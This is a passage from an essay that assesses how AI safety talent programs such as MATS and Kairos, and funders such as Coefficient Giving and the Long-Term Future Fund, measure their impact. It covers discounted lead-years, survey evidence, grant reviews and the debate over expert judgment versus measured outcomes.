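In the invented example, one of the three extra leads at year five would never have become a lead without the program, and the other two would have become leads two years later. Counting all three as added understates the cost per added lead, while counting only the first leaves out the four years of leadership gained because the other two started earlier.

A lead-year, meaning one year that one person spends as a lead, puts both effects in the same unit. Suppose a lead who would not otherwise exist works as one for 10 years. A two-year speed-up is then worth a fifth as much, if the person would stop leading at the same age either way. But this treats a year of leadership in 2031 as equal to one in 2041. If each year's research is worth a fraction d of the previous year's, a speed-up of s years is worth

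(1 − dˢ) / (1 − dᴺ)

of an added lead who works for N years.

The Center for AI Safety used a d of 0.8, arguing that early researchers can shape a small field before it grows. It acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety research will need more advanced models than exist today, and gave the example of someone who thinks research gains 20 percent in value each year. The table shows how much the choice of d matters when s is 2 and N is 10. The last column is $5 million divided by the value of one added lead and two speed-ups.

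| Value of research a year later | Value of a two-year speed-up, as a share of an added lead | Cost per added lead or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 8% | $4.3 million |
| The same | 20% | $3.6 million |
| 20% less | 40% | $2.8 million |
| 50% less | 75% | $2.0 million |

For someone who expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, as Kidd does, the relevant rows are near the bottom of the table, where getting a lead two years sooner is worth nearly as much as adding one. This supports MATS's emphasis on speed if the program does save people years and if those who lead two years earlier lead equally well, though with less experience they may choose worse questions or supervise people badly.

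An evaluator with a comparison group could add up the lead-years in each group over a fixed period, such as 10 years, discount the later ones, and divide the program's cost by the difference. This avoids having to decide which leads the program added and which it sped up. The evaluator should publish the date each person started to lead, so that readers who prefer another discount rate can redo the calculation.

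## How funders have judged their own grants

Funders have to commit money years before anyone can estimate a cost per added lead, so they decide on weaker evidence. Two funders have publicly documented the evidence they used. Coefficient Giving pays for large programs, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and Kairos. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, specialized in small grants to individuals and early-stage projects.

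### The argument for capacity-building

Coefficient Giving uses "capacity-building" to mean work that brings more talented people into preventing global catastrophes, mostly those AI might cause. Its capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), team member Asya Bergal argued that people in the field greatly underrate this work.

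Bergal argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career in AI safety has nearly doubled their own lifetime impact. This is true only if people's careers are easy to influence, and her main evidence that they are is a 2023 survey, a successor to the funder's 2020 survey. The 329 respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and they named the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25 percent, followed by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, by 20 percent. Only six people, or 2 percent, named MATS, but the survey mostly reflects the years 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely begun.

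The 60 percent is a share of respondents, not a share of the credit. If everyone gave four answers and each person in the 60 percent named one funded program, funded programs would have received only 15 percent of the answers. Bergal also warned that her team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity-building, and that people may have thought of programs Coefficient Giving funds because it was running the survey. She wrote that the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she did not publish corrected figures. Like the 2020 survey, this one mostly missed people who had joined a university group and then done something else.

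Bergal added nine career stories, which she described as somewhat cherry-picked, including two from her colleagues at Coefficient Giving. One of these colleagues, Catherine Brewer, guessed that knowing people in Oxford who were thinking about AI safety had made her take it seriously about six months sooner. Marius Hobbhahn again credited MATS with Apollo Research's existence, but said his personal grants had also been very important because they removed his worries about whether the work was financially responsible. This suggests that the money made a real difference, which his grantmakers had left open.

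The post contains no estimate of what it costs to bring one more person into the field, let alone to add a lead. Bergal wrote that she had no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with direct work and offered her intuitions instead. She also asked four people outside capacity-building for their views, two at Coefficient Giving and two at the research organization Redwood Research. All four were favorable, though Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, didn't know how many of the people she wanted to recruit were capable of founding such organizations. Taken together, this evidence makes it likely that some programs changed some careers, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two programs or decide how large a grant should be.

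### Modeled returns and uneven records

A different team at Coefficient Giving, which works on effective giving and careers, does publish estimates of its returns. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes the team's first open call for organizations that help people move into high-impact careers. The call wasn't specific to AI, and global health was the most common focus among grants tied to particular causes. The team awarded about $13.1 million to 28 organizations and estimated that each dollar would produce about $5,500 of social benefit. At that rate, the full sum would produce about $72 billion. The team called the estimates early and uncertain.

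The most common grants went to career advising and fellowship programs in countries such as Sweden, France and Poland. The team compared these programs by how many high-impact career changes they could bring about for their budget, and required them to meet a fixed bar. This measure is close to cost per outcome, which almost none of the 17 audited AI safety programs publish. But the team also found "a wide range of how applicants monitor their outcomes", so a career change counted by one applicant may not be equivalent to one counted by another.

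The team said it was considering an internal project to help set and share clearer standards. It had written almost the same sentence in June 2025, when it was still part of Open Philanthropy and was reviewing an earlier call for organizations that promote effective giving. The project would fit its plans, because Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger*, from March 2026, lists research on evaluating impact among its areas of work. One of the 28 grants also pays for measurement directly, by helping the ODI Fellowship, which places economists in the governments of poorer countries, study its long-term effects on careers and institutions.

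The call also tested how well the team knew its field. The team had estimated a 25 percent chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and it received 474. Many of the strongest came from organizations well outside the effective altruism network, including several the team had not known about.

### The $50 million for Kairos

Kairos runs SPAR, a remote research mentorship program, supports university groups and holds workshops. In 2026 it announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. The auditor of the 17 programs wrote that Kairos had raised this money on a "shallow retrospective" that looked at around 80 people. Kairos did use that phrase, but the 80 were the successes left after a wider search. An AI agent searched all of Kairos's past program data for people now working full time on AI safety, then staff checked each one by hand and kept only those at organizations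 they considered committed to the mission. Kairos called the result conservative and didn't say that the grant was based on it.

The retrospective is still weak evidence for a grant of this size. Kairos didn't publish the number of past participants, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. That number may be large, since SPAR alone expected to accept more than 500 people in its latest round. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80 because many had no contact with any other AI safety program, its programs reach people early, and it surveys participants before and after. But the people who had no contact with other programs might have found one if Kairos hadn't existed. The 80 also includes jobs of any seniority, with no separate count of leads.

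In the informal survey on AI grantmaking, the median respondent valued one extra technical researcher from a program like MATS at $125,000. At that value, to be worth its cost, the $50 million grant would have to bring in 400 people who would not have come otherwise. That is five times the number Kairos found, and Kairos didn't subtract those who would have come anyway. This is only a rough guide, because Kairos also plans to train generalists, build a shared database and incubate new organizations, and the survey didn't put a value on those.

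Coefficient Giving has not published its reasons for the grant. In March, about five months before the grant was announced, Bergal hinted at how her wider argument applied to Kairos, writing that there was "massive" evidence for all three of its main activities. That evidence presumably includes the 2023 survey, in which university groups came first. But Kairos started in mid-2024, so the survey can show that university groups had mattered, but not that Kairos supports them well.

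Kairos also thanked Bergal and her team for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. Their help may well have improved the plans, but it means Coefficient Giving will partly be judging its own advice when it decides whether to renew the grant. One commenter on the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too many new directions at once and probably overestimating how clear the criteria for success were in each.

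### Studies of MATS that nobody else has seen

Coefficient Giving may have much better evidence than it publishes. In the discussion of the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them publicly. He guessed that the funder had done the same for its other large grantees.

Kidd is in a good position to know that the studies exist, but he benefits if readers assume they were favorable. Continued funding suggests they were not damning. Outsiders can't tell whether the studies compared fellows with rejected applicants, how they defined success, or whether they counted research leads. They could be better than any public evaluation or rely on the same alumni surveys.

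### Grading the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees

The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish its reasons for each grant. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), for example, the managers supported Ought, a nonprofit that tries to apply alignment ideas in real products, because they judged it promising, with a strong team and an interesting approach worth trying. Two years later, Sempere (2021) checked in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* how the grants from that round and the previous one had turned out.

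Nuño Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone, and judged whether each project had met expectations. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. His results for the other 23 are below.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
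| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which he found intuitively disappointing. The rate in his own table is somewhat higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48 percent) doing at least as well as expected. He could find little about six of the others, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48 percent, if all six failed, to 74 percent, if all six succeeded. He had been inclined to treat a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he learned that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

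Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. Sempere graded this grant "more successful than expected", but noted that the real question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure. The other example was a $50,000 grant for a community center for rationalists and effective altruists in Moscow. Its organizer said the grant had kept the center open until it could support itself, and Sempere graded the grant "as successful as expected".

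Both grades depend on what the fund expected, much of which Sempere had to infer because he found the published reasoning for some grants opaque. A modest project of which the fund expected little could earn the top grade, while an ambitious one that achieved far more got a lower grade. The grades therefore don't show how much good the grants did or how many grantees became leads. The review gives one clue about selection, which is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. Some of them might have continued without the money.

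Sempere has not published the full review, which gives a verdict on each grantee, because most grantees had taken risks in good faith, a bad public review could hurt them, and his judgments were speculative enough that some would be wrong. He shared it with some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar.

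### More grants and fewer records

The fund then grew quickly, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which Bergal (2023) wrote when she stepped down as its chair. The fund made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Its part-time managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed public reports because the managers were overwhelmed, and had let grantees ask that their grants not be mentioned publicly at all. Grants with no public mention made up 11 percent of the money recommended between January 2022 and April 2023.

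Bergal defended both changes as a tradeoff between informing the community and making more good grants, and thought the privacy had attracted better applicants. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that from May 2023 to March 2024, 25 grantees asked for anonymity and another 13, whose grants totaled about $530,000, asked for no public report.

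In the comments on Bergal's post, Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, wrote that managers with little time relied on personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. As a result, they were much more likely to fund people they already knew and could easily miss promising strangers. If she is right, the fund's success rate would partly reflect whom the managers knew, and a review of grantees would leave out the promising people they missed.

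In late 2023, the charity adviser Giving What We Can recommended the fund to donors in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. It found that the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, and it saw no clearly better alternative. It also said the fund should respond faster and record its reasoning more often and more carefully. These findings cover how the fund chose grants, not what became of the grantees. Each evaluation in that round took about 10 researcher-days, including planning and communication.

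Nobody appears to have published a systematic review of the LTFF's larger later rounds, and the fund has now closed. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one of its managers explained that its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, would not keep the old name because the track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people and a new team hadn't earned it. Giving What We Can lists the new fund, which launched in August 2026, but has not evaluated it (*Effective Altruism Funds*).

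### Expert judgment or measured effects

In the discussion of the audit, Kidd doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily be better than an investigation by Coefficient Giving, which he thought employed most of the best AI safety grantmakers. He argued that the main benefit of AI safety work is a lower risk of human extinction, which nobody can observe in the near term, and that early measures such as jobs and citations can mislead. He concluded that judging a program takes a detailed understanding of new research and AI strategy. He also thought that anyone who expects disaster by default might reasonably fund many long shots. When challenged, he clarified that he would prefer a capable independent team, and would fund one himself if that weren't a conflict of interest, but that people with the necessary expertise are very hard to hire.

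His critics replied that choosing grants and measuring their effects take different skills. One critic, who was used to global health, compared Coefficient Giving to GiveWell, which recommends charities but relies on specialists to measure whether a treatment works. Another commenter wrote that the criteria for success could be as complex as the funder liked, as long as it fixed them before the study began. Others wanted the funder to publish its findings so that applicants and donors could use them and outsiders could correct mistakes. One of them acknowledged that revealing how a funder decides might corrupt its process, presumably because applicants would learn what to emphasize.

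The case for speed is strongest when grantmakers' time is scarce. A recruiter for Coefficient Giving's AI teams estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, two weeks spent on an evaluation would delay about $1.2 million in grants. But an evaluation can be done after a grant is made, and much of the work doesn't need a grantmaker. Kairos, for example, used an AI agent to find its alumni. At ten minutes each, someone could look up all 263 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from the year to March 2023 in about 44 hours. Experts would then be needed only to judge the most important work.

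If a few rare successes produce most of a fund's value, an evaluator has to examine many grants to find them. Suppose one grant in 50 is such a success. A review of 23 grants would have a 63 percent chance of including none, so Sempere's disappointing rate is weak evidence of whether the fund was making good bets. A review of 263 grants should include about five, with a less than 1 percent chance of including none. Those 263 grants are now more than three and a half years old, about as long as Apollo Research has existed. An evaluator could count the research leads among the recipients to test the claim that the managers were good at picking rare successes, but would still need a comparison with rejected applicants to show what difference the money made.

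Privacy is a good reason to withhold verdicts on individuals, but a weaker reason to withhold them on an organization with a large public budget. One commenter asked Coefficient Giving to publish its internal estimates for grants of $10 million or more, a threshold that would exclude nearly all individuals. Funders can also share more about grants to individuals. Sempere published totals without names. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs its own grants program, and its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects grantees' reports from one and three years after the grant, with the funder's commentary. Many grantees did not reply, some because the request went to their spam folders, so the updates, like an alumni survey, miss people who don't respond.

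The dispute over criteria may be easier to settle than it looks, because a funder can write down what it expects from a grant without a perfect measure of impact. Before funding Kairos, for example, Coefficient Giving could have recorded how many people it expected to be working in the field when the grant ended, how many of them it thought would have been there anyway, and how many it expected to be leading research five years later. An outsider could check the first and third figures without seeing the funder's private reasoning, but checking the second would require a comparison group.

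The same approach could test the experts themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers are sending up to three-quarters of its remaining money mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform. Evaluators there rank the projects, and funders choose how much weight to give each evaluator. The first round should distribute between $15 million and $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. If the platform keeps those rankings, someone could compare them a few years later with what the projects achieved, including the projects that received nothing, to see whether some evaluators are better at spotting future leads.
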